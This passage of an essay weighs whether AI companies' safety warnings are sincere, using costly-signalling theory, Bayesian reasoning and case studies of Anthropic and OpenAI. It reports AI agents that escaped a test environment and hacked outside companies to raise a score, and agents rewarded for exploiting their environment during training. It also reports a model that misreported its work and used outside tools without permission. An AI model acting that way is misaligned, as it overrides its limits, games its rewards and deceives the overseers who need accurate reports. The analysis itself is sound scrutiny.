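Likewise, an act distinguishes people whose warnings are sincere from those whose warnings are strategic only if it would leave the sincere better off and the strategic worse off.

Suppose two companies each warn that their new model is dangerous. Holding the model back would earn either company public trust worth $2 billion, and would cost both the same amount in lost profit. The strategic company therefore holds the model back if the lost profit is below $2 billion. The sincere company would also pay $1.5 billion to avoid the harm the model might do, so it holds the model back if the lost profit is below $3.5 billion. Outsiders learn something from a delay only if it costs between $2 billion and $3.5 billion, because both companies would accept a smaller loss and neither would accept a larger one.

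Newport's demand that worried companies stop building AI at once is probably above that range, so a refusal tells outsiders little.

A sacrifice can distinguish a sincere speaker from a strategic one even if both would lose the same amount, provided the sincere speaker gains more from being trusted. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* notes that people can credibly reveal private information by destroying money, even though this costs everyone the same, because someone who gains more from the listener's trust will burn more to get it. With warnings, however, the person who gains most from trust may be the strategic one. Patell and Guest make this point about countries that might gain overwhelming power from AI. A country that secretly plans to dominate its rivals has more to gain from looking harmless than a peaceful country does, so it will make any upfront sacrifice that the peaceful one would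 make. Similarly, a company that wants light regulation so that it can cut corners later might give up more for a reputation for safety than a careful company would.

A costly signal can also waste resources. The economist David Autor points out in lecture notes on Spence's paper that people may spend more resources revealing information than the information is worth to society. If a company withheld a harmless medical model to prove it was serious, much of the harm would fall on patients. Critics would do better to ask for acts that also reduce the danger, such as more testing.

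### Four kinds of costly signal

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, applies four kinds of costly signal to AI. The four kinds come from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), which sorts signals by whether the sender bears the cost now or later and whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards.

| Kind | When the sender pays | CSET's example in AI | How a strategic company could copy it |
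|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models | Promise little, or break the promise once that pays |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Large investments in testing facilities | Build facilities that its products need anyway |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continuing checks on how data centres use AI chips | Stop paying once attention has moved on |
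| Reducible costs | Now, but it can recover them by keeping its word | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret | Choose research that also improves its products |

Reducible costs are the least familiar kind. In Quek's example, a country builds bomb shelters before a possible war. The shelters cost money now but would reduce its losses if it fought, so its threat to fight becomes more believable. Patell and Guest adapt the idea to promises of restraint. A country could place assets with a third party and get them back only if it kept its promise. An AI company could similarly deposit $5 billion and lose it if it released a model without the promised tests. This would work only if breaking the promise was worth less than $5 billion to the company.

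Quek also tested how people react to the four kinds. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory. Each person read about one kind of signal, with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, and rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat. For sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands, a cost of 2 made the threat no more believable than a cost of 0, but a cost of 10 made it much more believable. Reducible costs were the only kind that made a difference at 2. If people judge companies the same way, most small sacrifices for safety won't persuade them. But the experiments didn't test whether people's judgments were right, and a large cost might impress an audience even if a bluffer would also accept it.

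Two further problems arise because AI could change the sender. Patell and Guest call the first the power shift problem. A penalty that looks large to a country today may look trivial once AI has made that country far richer and stronger. Fear of losing customers might keep a company to its promises now, but much less so if the company expected its next model to dominate the world economy. The second is the type shift problem, which is that people change their minds and organisations change their leaders. A sacrifice Anthropic's founders made in 2021 is therefore weaker evidence about the much larger company Anthropic is now.

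### Signals that are easy to fake

Most signals are easy to fake, so a signal carries more information when an insincere sender would struggle to produce it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) borrows two examples from biology. A gazelle that sees a predator may jump high into the air, which a slow or sick gazelle can't do. Poisonous frogs have bright colours that warn predators off, but some harmless frogs have the same colours. A published list of ethical principles is like the frog's colours, since any company can write one. An invitation to outside experts to test whatever they choose is closer to the gazelle's jump, because a company with dangerous models would find it hard to pass the tests.

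Even tests can be faked, though. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, cites Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. An AI company might likewise show auditors a safer model than the one it uses. Brundage suggests paying rewards to whistleblowers who report such deception, as American financial regulators do for fraud. He also notes that inspectors routinely check chemical factories for weapons production without giving away trade secrets. Similar inspections of AI companies would be more difficult, because a general-purpose model has so many possible uses, but they would make faking much harder.

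A reliable signal can also stop being reliable once people reward it, which economists call Goodhart's law. Rosenstock's example is a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India, which led people to breed cobras. If investors and journalists praise every company that delays a model, companies will begin to delay models for the praise. What people said and did before such behaviour was rewarded is therefore better evidence than similar behaviour today.

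### How far evidence should move belief

Bayes' rule can combine these considerations. After a new piece of evidence, the odds that a speaker is sincere equal the previous odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the speaker is sincere, divided by its probability if the speaker is strategic.

Suppose an outsider thinks a company is as likely to be sincere as strategic. The company then issues a public warning, which 90% of sincere companies and 80% of strategic ones would do. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1, so the probability that the company is sincere rises only from 50% to 53%. The warning might be heartfelt, but it barely helps the outsider judge the company's sincerity because most strategic companies would have issued it too.

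If the same outsider instead sees the company delay a profitable model, which 60% of sincere companies and 30% of strategic ones would do, the ratio is 2 and the outsider's belief that the company is sincere rises to 67%. If the company could have delayed the model but didn't, the ratio is 0.4 / 0.7 and that belief falls to 36%. So an act can be informative even if many sincere companies wouldn't do it, as long as strategic companies are much less likely to do it.

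These percentages are invented, and people who disagree about AI companies would choose different ones. A critic who thinks that half of all strategic companies would delay a model for the publicity gets a ratio of only 1.2, and a belief of 55%. Arguments about sincerity are often about how likely a company would be to do the same thing without believing its own warning. People can look for evidence of this, for example by checking what companies that play down the danger do in similar circumstances.

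The likelihood ratios of several signs can be multiplied together only if the signs are independent, meaning that once we know whether the company is sincere, seeing one of them doesn't make the others any more likely. Suppose a company has published a warning, signed a statement, hired safety researchers, made a pledge and delayed a model, and that each of these has a likelihood ratio of 2. If they are independent, their combined ratio is 32, which would raise our belief that the company is sincere from 50% to 97%.

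The five signs might instead all follow from one decision to make safety part of the company's brand. If 60% of sincere companies and 30% of strategic ones would make that decision, and those that made it would do all five things, the five signs together have a ratio of 2, the same as one sign alone. Belief that the company is sincere should then stop at 67%, even if a sixth or seventh sign of the same kind appears.

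The 1,386 AI workers who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did not each provide independent evidence, because many worked for the same few companies, had read the same research and could see that their colleagues and bosses had signed. Agreement among ten people who had reached the same view separately, from different evidence, might be stronger evidence.

### Five tests and what defeats them

Outsiders can test a warning by asking whether the speaker gave up anything to make it, whether it limits what the speaker can do later, whether the speaker says the same thing to different audiences, whether people without the same incentive agree, and whether the speaker makes specific predictions that could turn out wrong. A strategic speaker who is clever or lucky could pass any one of these tests.

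A sacrifice doesn't pass the cost test if the company expects to earn back what it gives up. A purely selfish company would give up $1 billion in sales if it expected the good press to bring in $1.2 billion from new customers. The relevant figure is the cost minus what the company expected to gain in reputation, recruitment and political goodwill. Some apparent sacrifices may also have cost little in the first place. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reports that some sceptics wondered whether Anthropic limited the release of Mythos because it lacked the computing capacity to serve more customers. Anthropic said that its only motive was safety. If the sceptics were right, the limit cost Anthropic little, because it couldn't have served those customers anyway.

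The test of binding force is who can release the company from its promise. A promise means little if the company can rewrite it, judge its own compliance, or satisfy it by doing what it already planned to do. Rosenstock adds that the people who draft a pledge may honestly report what they intend, but outsiders learn nothing from the pledge about what the company will do. Those people may leave, or lose an argument with the sales department. Finding out what companies have given up, and which promises they kept, requires looking at the record of their conduct.

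Consistency across audiences is useful evidence of sincerity because a strategic speaker has little reason to keep up an act in private. If a chief executive warns the public about extinction but tells colleagues that the danger is nonsense, that is strong evidence that the warning is insincere. But a speaker who expects a leak or a lawsuit can keep up the act in private emails too. Documents that companies write for legal protection are also poor evidence. American companies that sell shares must disclose serious risks, and their lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of, so a sincere company and a strategic one might print similar warnings. Private messages written before the speaker had any reason to expect outside readers are the most revealing of the things companies tell investors, courts and each other.

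Agreement from people who have nothing to gain is evidence that a warning is true as well as sincere, but such people are hard to find. An academic may have no shares in an AI company but depend on it for research money, access to models or a future job, and critics and campaigners have careers and reputations at stake too. Even independent experts may have learned most of what they know from the companies. Rosenstock warns that companies could "launder" their messages through universities and governments, perhaps by accident, because so much of the newest knowledge about AI is inside companies. An outsider can then repeat a company's claim as their own opinion, so two sources seem to agree when there is only one.

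Predictions that can fail are valuable because the speaker risks embarrassment. Vague wording removes that risk. In September 2026, Amodei feared that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. If nothing of the kind has happened by September 2027, he can still say correctly that it could have. A forecast that gave a probability, a date and a measurable amount of damage would be a much better test, especially alongside many others, because if one event given a 20% chance doesn't happen, that is weak evidence about whether 20% was right. Companies can also make some of their own predictions come true by forecasting a more capable model and then building it. Being good at predicting what AI can do doesn't show that someone is good at predicting whether people will lose control of it.

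A good overall record can mislead too. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, describe a dealer who knows that 30% of a set of used cars are good. The dealer promises to pass all the good ones and enough of the bad ones that 60% pass in total. Buyers would accept a car that passed, since half of those would be good. But if buyers see only the total, the dealer can fail the good cars, keep them, and pass only bad ones, as long as 60% still pass. Similarly, an AI company might warn about a believable share of its models but choose which ones by whether a warning would help or hurt sales. Outsiders therefore have to check each warning against what that model turned out to do.

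These tests are most useful when the same trick wouldn't defeat several of them. A company that wants a good reputation may make both a sacrifice and impressive public promises for that reason, so passing both tests is little better evidence than passing one. A sacrifice together with private messages from years earlier is better evidence, because a publicity campaign could explain the sacrifice but not the messages.

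### Why motivated belief passes most of the tests

Tests designed to catch liars don't catch people with motivated beliefs, because those people honestly believe what they say. A founder might be wrongly convinced that their company is the only one careful enough to build powerful AI. They would say so in private, put their own savings into the company and sign promises they expect to keep. They may even pass up an easier way to get rich elsewhere. A founder with sound judgment would behave the same way.

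Suppose an outsider thinks a speaker is equally likely to be sincere with sound judgment, motivated, or strategic, and then finds private emails that match the speaker's public warnings. If such emails exist for 90% of speakers with sound judgment, 90% of motivated ones and 40% of strategic ones, the chance that the speaker is strategic falls from 33% to 18%. The chances of sound judgment and motivated belief each rise to 41%, so the emails don't help the outsider tell those two apart.

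Two of the five tests can still help, because people without the speaker's interests are less likely to share a belief that those interests produced, and predictions based on wishful thinking should fail more often. The timing of a change in opinion is also useful evidence. If someone's view of a danger changed just after they gained a stake in the answer, and no new evidence had appeared, the stake probably influenced the change. A view deserves more trust if someone held it before they had any stake and kept it after the stake gave them a reason to abandon it.

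For leaders of AI companies, the belief most likely to be motivated by self-interest is that AI will be safer if they build it, not that AI is dangerous. An outsider can therefore accept their alarm as honest and well founded while doubting that they should be the ones to build the technology.

### Why interest does not settle truth

Proof that a speaker is purely strategic wouldn't show that the warning is false. In Sobel and Crawford's example, a government that can learn nothing from a company responds at 0.5 rather than 0, as it would have if the company had said nothing. People who discover that a warning is purely strategic should go back to what they believed before they heard it, and then look for better evidence.

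The American chemical company DuPont was on both sides of such an argument. It was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont spent years arguing that nobody had proved this, though it promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they endangered health.

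In 1986 DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making them. By then it was developing substitutes and better placed than most of its competitors to sell them. The substitutes were more expensive, so few customers would have bought them while CFCs remained on sale. A phase-out therefore offered DuPont a new market, much as the theory of raising rivals' costs would predict. But the evidence had also become much stronger. British scientists had reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and DuPont's 1988 announcement came days after a large scientific panel confirmed that ozone was declining. Outsiders couldn't easily tell how much of the company's change of mind was due to the evidence and how much to the new market.

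People could judge the danger without knowing DuPont's motives. The warning about the ozone layer was right in the 1970s, when DuPont had a financial interest in doubting it, and still right by the late 1980s, when DuPont stood to gain from supporting restrictions. Someone who correctly saw that DuPont would profit from the phase-out, and opposed it for that reason, would have been wrong about the ozone layer.

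The question about ozone was easier to settle than the one about AI because scientists could measure ozone from the ground, aircraft and satellites. Nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe that way, so people argue so much about the motives of those who warn of it.

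## What companies gave up for safety and which promises they kept

AI companies' actions are better evidence of their motives than their statements. A sacrifice is the strongest evidence when the company expected to lose more than it gained, and a promise is strongest when someone outside the company can enforce it. By these standards, the companies' sacrifices look like stronger evidence than their promises.

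### Holding back the first Claude

Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and kept it off the market. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude the following March, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4.

One of CSET's three case studies of costly signals covers how companies develop and release language models, and it contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for about six months and published a long document about its dangers, but ChatGPT had already set off a rush among competitors that overshadowed this signal. Anthropic had shown restraint by waiting to release its model until a comparable product was on sale. Altman reproached Helen Toner, who co-wrote the study and sat on OpenAI's board at the time, for its publication.

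The delay is evidence of Anthropic's motives only to the extent that the company expected to lose something by waiting. It may have lost Anthropic the lead in chatbots, but in mid-2022 few people expected a chatbot to be worth much. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and its success surprised OpenAI's staff. Anthropic was also a year old and poorly equipped to serve millions of users, so an ordinary start-up in its position might have waited too.

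Anthropic probably didn't delay for publicity, because hardly anyone outside the field was praising AI companies for restraint in 2022. It could mainly hope for respect from safety-minded recruits and donors. The delay is therefore moderate evidence that its leaders meant what they said that year. It is no evidence that they would hold back after a competitor moved, because they stopped holding back when one did.

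### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to drop them. It refused, so President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that a foreign enemy might use for sabotage.

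Anthropic could easily afford to lose the contract, since its revenue was then running at about $14 billion a year. The designation was a much greater threat because military contractors might have had to drop Claude too. Anthropic sued, and its finance chief told the court that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

The refusal also won Anthropic public sympathy, and Claude reached the top of Apple's download chart within days. Anthropic couldn't have counted on either when it refused, but it knew what the punishment would be because Hegseth had spelled it out in advance. By August Anthropic's revenue had more than quadrupled, so the punishment turned out to be bearable, but nobody knew in February that it would be.

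OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline and said the contract respected the same two limits. Critics doubted that the wording would enforce those limits. Either way, OpenAI had found terms the Pentagon would sign, and a purely commercial company in Anthropic's place would probably have looked for them too.

Of all the cases here, this is the best evidence that Anthropic will give something up for a principle, but it is only indirect evidence that its warnings of extinction are sincere. Anthropic objected to mass surveillance because it threatens civil liberties, and to fully autonomous weapons largely because today's models aren't reliable enough. Someone could agree with both objections and still dismiss the risk of extinction.

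### OpenAI's pause after the break-ins

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents had escaped a locked test environment. The agents, which were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, had also hacked into a second company, Modal Labs. Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training, Axios reported.

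OpenAI's pause covered only some aspects of training and lasted two weeks, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model tries tasks and engineers reward good results. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that in late August OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

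OpenAI also delayed a product, announcing on 7 August that it was slowing the release of its Astra model because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks later. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, and described stronger protections against misuse. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

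Even a company with no fear of extinction would have had good reasons to pause. Its agents had just broken into other companies' computers, so it faced lawsuits, angry customers and possible regulation. The training was partly at fault. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment when their proper tools failed, and that OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded them for it. Continuing that training might have made the product worse.

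Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of sincere companies and 80% of strategic ones would pause for two weeks after such an incident. A sincere company would then be only about 1.2 times as likely to pause as a strategic one, so the pause would raise an outsider's belief in OpenAI's sincerity from 50% to just 54%. Holding back the largest run is better evidence because it delays future models as well as a current one, and the evidence gets stronger the longer the hold lasts.

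With the pause, OpenAI also kept at least part of a promise. The 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous models, called for it to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI slowed down as Astra approached that level, but it decided for itself when the safeguards were adequate, and it did so within a month.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning after the recent incidents. Because both slowed down, each lost less ground than it would have by slowing down alone. This is encouraging for anyone hoping for a joint slowdown, but it makes each company's slowdown weaker evidence of how much it would sacrifice for safety.

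### The model OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but it confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

GPT-6.1 was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had got worse in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pressed on without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

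These are the kinds of fault that people who fear losing control of AI worry about most, but they are also ordinary product defects. A business that pays an agent to update its accounts doesn't want it to lie about whether it did so, or to send the accounts to an outside service. An AI company that cared only about sales might have cancelled the model for the same reasons.

When OpenAI cancelled the launch, it said it would concentrate on making later, even more capable models safer. It gave up some months of sales of one model but could still use what it had learned from building that model. In return it got headlines about putting safety first, two weeks after Altman had endorsed pacing and the day before AI companies signed the White House Accord. Still, many software companies release products with known faults and fix them later, and OpenAI had competitors close behind. The cancellation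 is slight evidence of sincerity and better evidence that OpenAI's safety staff could stop a launch.

### Two lists about Anthropic

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of the non-profit Encode AI asked what kind of company Anthropic really was, and listed nine things it had done that seemed to contradict its warnings. Amodei replied with a list of his own. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange.

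Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of computing power, an in-house chip design team, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. It also included a letter to Congress, later walked back, that gave a faulty set-up, rather than the model's aims, as the cause of incidents in which Claude had hacked strangers. Amodei answered that the spending was ordinary business and came before his call for pacing. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter and some other items better.

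Amodei's list included strict filters against biological weapons, support for export controls, and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. Constantin (2026) reports in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* that he also cited holding Mythos back for four months and turning away companies controlled from China. Earlier in the year, he had estimated that cutting off Chinese firms cost the company several hundred million dollars in revenue.

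Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions cost Anthropic a lot, but thinks that in several cases other considerations, some of them not visible to the public, left it little choice. The ban on Chinese customers is hard to interpret because it lost Anthropic real revenue but also kept its models away from companies that might learn to copy them, and pleased politicians who worry about China. The biological filters are clearer evidence of sincerity, since they annoy legitimate scientists, who are paying customers, and attract hardly any customers in return.

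Amodei's list covers money spent on safeguards, and Calvin's is mostly about speed, so the two contradict each other less than they seem to. A company could spend generously on safeguards and still refuse to fall behind. One of Calvin's examples is a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place".

### The promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. If its models became too capable for its safeguards, this system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause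 dangerous AI development*.

Anthropic kept the early part of this promise. In May 2025 it introduced the safeguards for its third level, including programs that detect and block requests about biological and chemical weapons. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the original announcement.

On 24 February 2026, three days before the Pentagon's deadline, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer contained the commitment to pause. The company gave three reasons:

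- Its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't prove they could help someone make a weapon, and longer studies finished only after more powerful models had come out.
- Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.
- One company might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

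The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds safety goals that Anthropic describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and risk reports on its models every three to six months. It also replaces the old commitment with a conditional one. TIME reported that Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

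Anthropic's own account supports the critics in one way. It met the third level "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but before it reached the levels that might have disrupted its operations much more, it dropped its commitment to pause. The commitment was supposed to withstand competitive pressure, yet in a statement to Business Insider, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation for the change, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

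How badly Anthropic broke its word depends on what it had promised. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building AI, but not in response to ordinary commercial competition. A 2024 revision added that Anthropic might lower its requirements if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In conversation, staff apparently made the policy sound more binding. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees describing it as tying the company to the mast on more than a dozen occasions. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely consider version 3 a broken commitment.

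Anthropic changed the policy openly and explained why. It says it considered keeping the commitment to pause but defining the higher levels so loosely that it would never have to, and rejected that option because it would undermine the policy's intended spirit. The revision is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders don't believe their warnings, but strong evidence that outsiders shouldn't rely on a promise the company can change on its own. The policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July.

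The new condition fails the same test, because Anthropic's leaders judge whether both parts of it are met. By September Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, so they could hardly deny that it was leading the race. But in its August risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from its models as low, so the condition didn't require a delay. Amodei's November promise to stop if Anthropic can't build AI safely also leaves the decision to Anthropic.

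### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI gave its new Superalignment team four years to solve the control problem. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that date. AI researchers compete for computing power inside a company, so this promise was more concrete than most.

The pledge was also smaller than it sounded. The 20% referred to the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, and its supply was growing quickly. If the supply doubled every year, the same amount would be 10% of the total in 2024, 5% in 2025 and 2.5% in 2026.

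OpenAI apparently didn't provide even that much computing power. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received close to the promised amount and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests. Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

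OpenAI gained favourable coverage from the promise and could use it to recruit safety researchers, since few other employers could offer so many chips. It risked little, because it published no records that would show whether it had kept its word. The public learned that it had not only because employees left and talked to journalists.

Of the broken promises here, this one counts most against sincerity. OpenAI already had its most popular product when it made the promise and was comfortably ahead of its competitors, so it can't plausibly blame them for failing to follow its example. In OpenAI's defense, the promise allowed four years, the company might have meant to provide most of the computing power later, and ChatGPT's popularity had left it short of chips. Its leaders may have meant the promise in July 2023 and then found, in every dispute over chips, that something else seemed more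 urgent.

### Musk's signature

Musk registered a company called X.AI in Nevada about two weeks before the pause letter of March 2023 came out, and he still signed the letter.

Musk didn't break the letter's terms by starting xAI, because they covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4. xAI had no model when it started, and Grok, which it announced in November, was weaker than GPT-4. But his signature is weak evidence that he was sincere, because a pause above the level of GPT-4 would have stopped OpenAI while leaving xAI free to hire people, buy chips and catch up.

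Musk would have signed whether he sincerely feared AI or only wanted time to catch up with OpenAI, so his signature is almost no evidence either way. His warnings about AI from years earlier are much better evidence of what he believes, but they also make it harder to explain why he started another competitor. His signature would have been stronger evidence if he had promised that xAI would stay below the same limit until its competitors had agreed to safety rules.

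### How companies score on their voluntary commitments

In July 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, including outside testing, protecting model weights from theft and labelling AI-generated content. More companies joined later, making 16 in all. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. The average score was a little over half of the available marks, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero.

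The study counted only what companies had made public, and they have good reasons to keep security arrangements secret, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. OpenAI's high score likewise reflects good documentation, which is compatible with breaking its promise on computing power. But outsiders learn almost nothing from a commitment that a company may be keeping in secret.

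In an agreement reached in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris the following February. Each framework would explain when the company would consider a model too dangerous to develop or release, though companies could choose the contents themselves. Twenty companies eventually signed. By METR's count, 12 of them had published a framework by the end of 2025, ten months after the deadline.

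In the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 *AI Safety Index*, a panel of experts gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+. None of the seven companies got better than a D for planning how to keep control of AI as capable as people. The institute campaigns against the race to build such AI, so its choice of questions may be harsh. But several of these companies expected to build such AI within years, and a company that believed its own warnings would probably have a good plan.

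These scores measure how reliable the companies' promises are, and only indirectly whether the companies are sincere. Nobody has scored similar companies that made no promises, so the studies can't show how much the promises changed what companies did. They do suggest, as a rough rule, that an AI company will probably keep a voluntary commitment, perhaps late, if it is easy to check and requires giving up little. Outsiders shouldn't count on a commitment that is hard to check or requires giving up a lot.

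### Letting outsiders look

Anthropic quickly kept Amodei's September promise to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. On 15 October, 33 days after he made it, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to get this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic also engaged SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

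METR wrote its review of 20 October under an older and weaker arrangement. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication or removed any part. It removed nothing, although the review was unflattering. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to be very dangerous. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

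Anthropic let this criticism appear just before it sold shares to the public, when a company interested only in its image would have been tempted to use the veto. Publication is therefore evidence that Anthropic wants real scrutiny. The evidence is only moderate, because Anthropic might also have judged that a suppressed review would leak and do more damage, and because investors would like the review's main finding that risk was low.

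Under the new terms, Anthropic has no veto but can still remove confidential information (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). The first results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators were free to give their main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

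That explanation may be sincere, since someone who fears a race has good reason not to publish ways to go faster. But a company protecting trade secrets would say the same thing, and outsiders can't tell which motive lay behind any particular deletion. METR did have the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, which most auditors' readers aren't told.

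The evaluators also disagreed with Anthropic about whether its models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had updated this threshold since its previous risk report. Without outside reviewers, the public would have had only Anthropic's word on whether its models had crossed a threshold that Anthropic itself had set.

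Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers "No." Besides the complaint about revocable authority that Karpf quotes, he argues that METR has too few staff and that they have too many friendships with the people they evaluate. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published either of its autumn reviews. The criticisms in those reviews show that METR is willing to embarrass Anthropic, but they don't answer his point about authority, because METR can tell the public that a model is dangerous but can't stop Anthropic from training it.

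Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, writes that a more basic problem is that AI companies' safety claims are currently too vague for anyone to confirm or refute, which leaves auditors little to verify. She wants evaluators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that outside scientists can judge both the company and the evaluators. By that standard, Anthropic made a lot of progress with the access it gave in October, then lost some of it with its November redactions.

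### Cheap restraint or lonely restraint

A sceptic can explain nearly all of this without supposing that anyone fears extinction. OpenAI paused after an embarrassing accident and cancelled a model after its own tests revealed faults that would have annoyed customers. Anthropic delayed its first chatbot when chatbots seemed worth little, and delayed Mythos when some suspected it lacked the computing power to serve everyone. Each act of restraint brought good publicity, and none made a company fall out of the race. When a promise began to threaten a company's place in the race, the company dropped it. Karpf points out that Anthropic called for a slowdown while it was winning, with two profitable quarters behind it and a claimed market of $30 trillion ahead. A company in that position can afford to lose some money on gestures.

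The Pentagon dispute is the hardest case for sceptics to explain as publicity. Anthropic risked billions of dollars, the government had announced the punishment in advance, and a competitor showed that a deal was available. The biological filters are also hard to explain this way.

On a charitable reading, the companies broke promises that no company could keep alone. Anthropic hoped in 2023 that its policy would lead competitors and governments to adopt similar rules. Competitors copied the format, but governments did little to enforce such rules, and a company that paused alone would have let others take the lead without making anyone much safer. In an assurance game, where each company would slow down if it trusted the others to do the same, a sincere company should stop promising to pause alone and start asking for a joint slowdown, and Anthropic did both in 2026.

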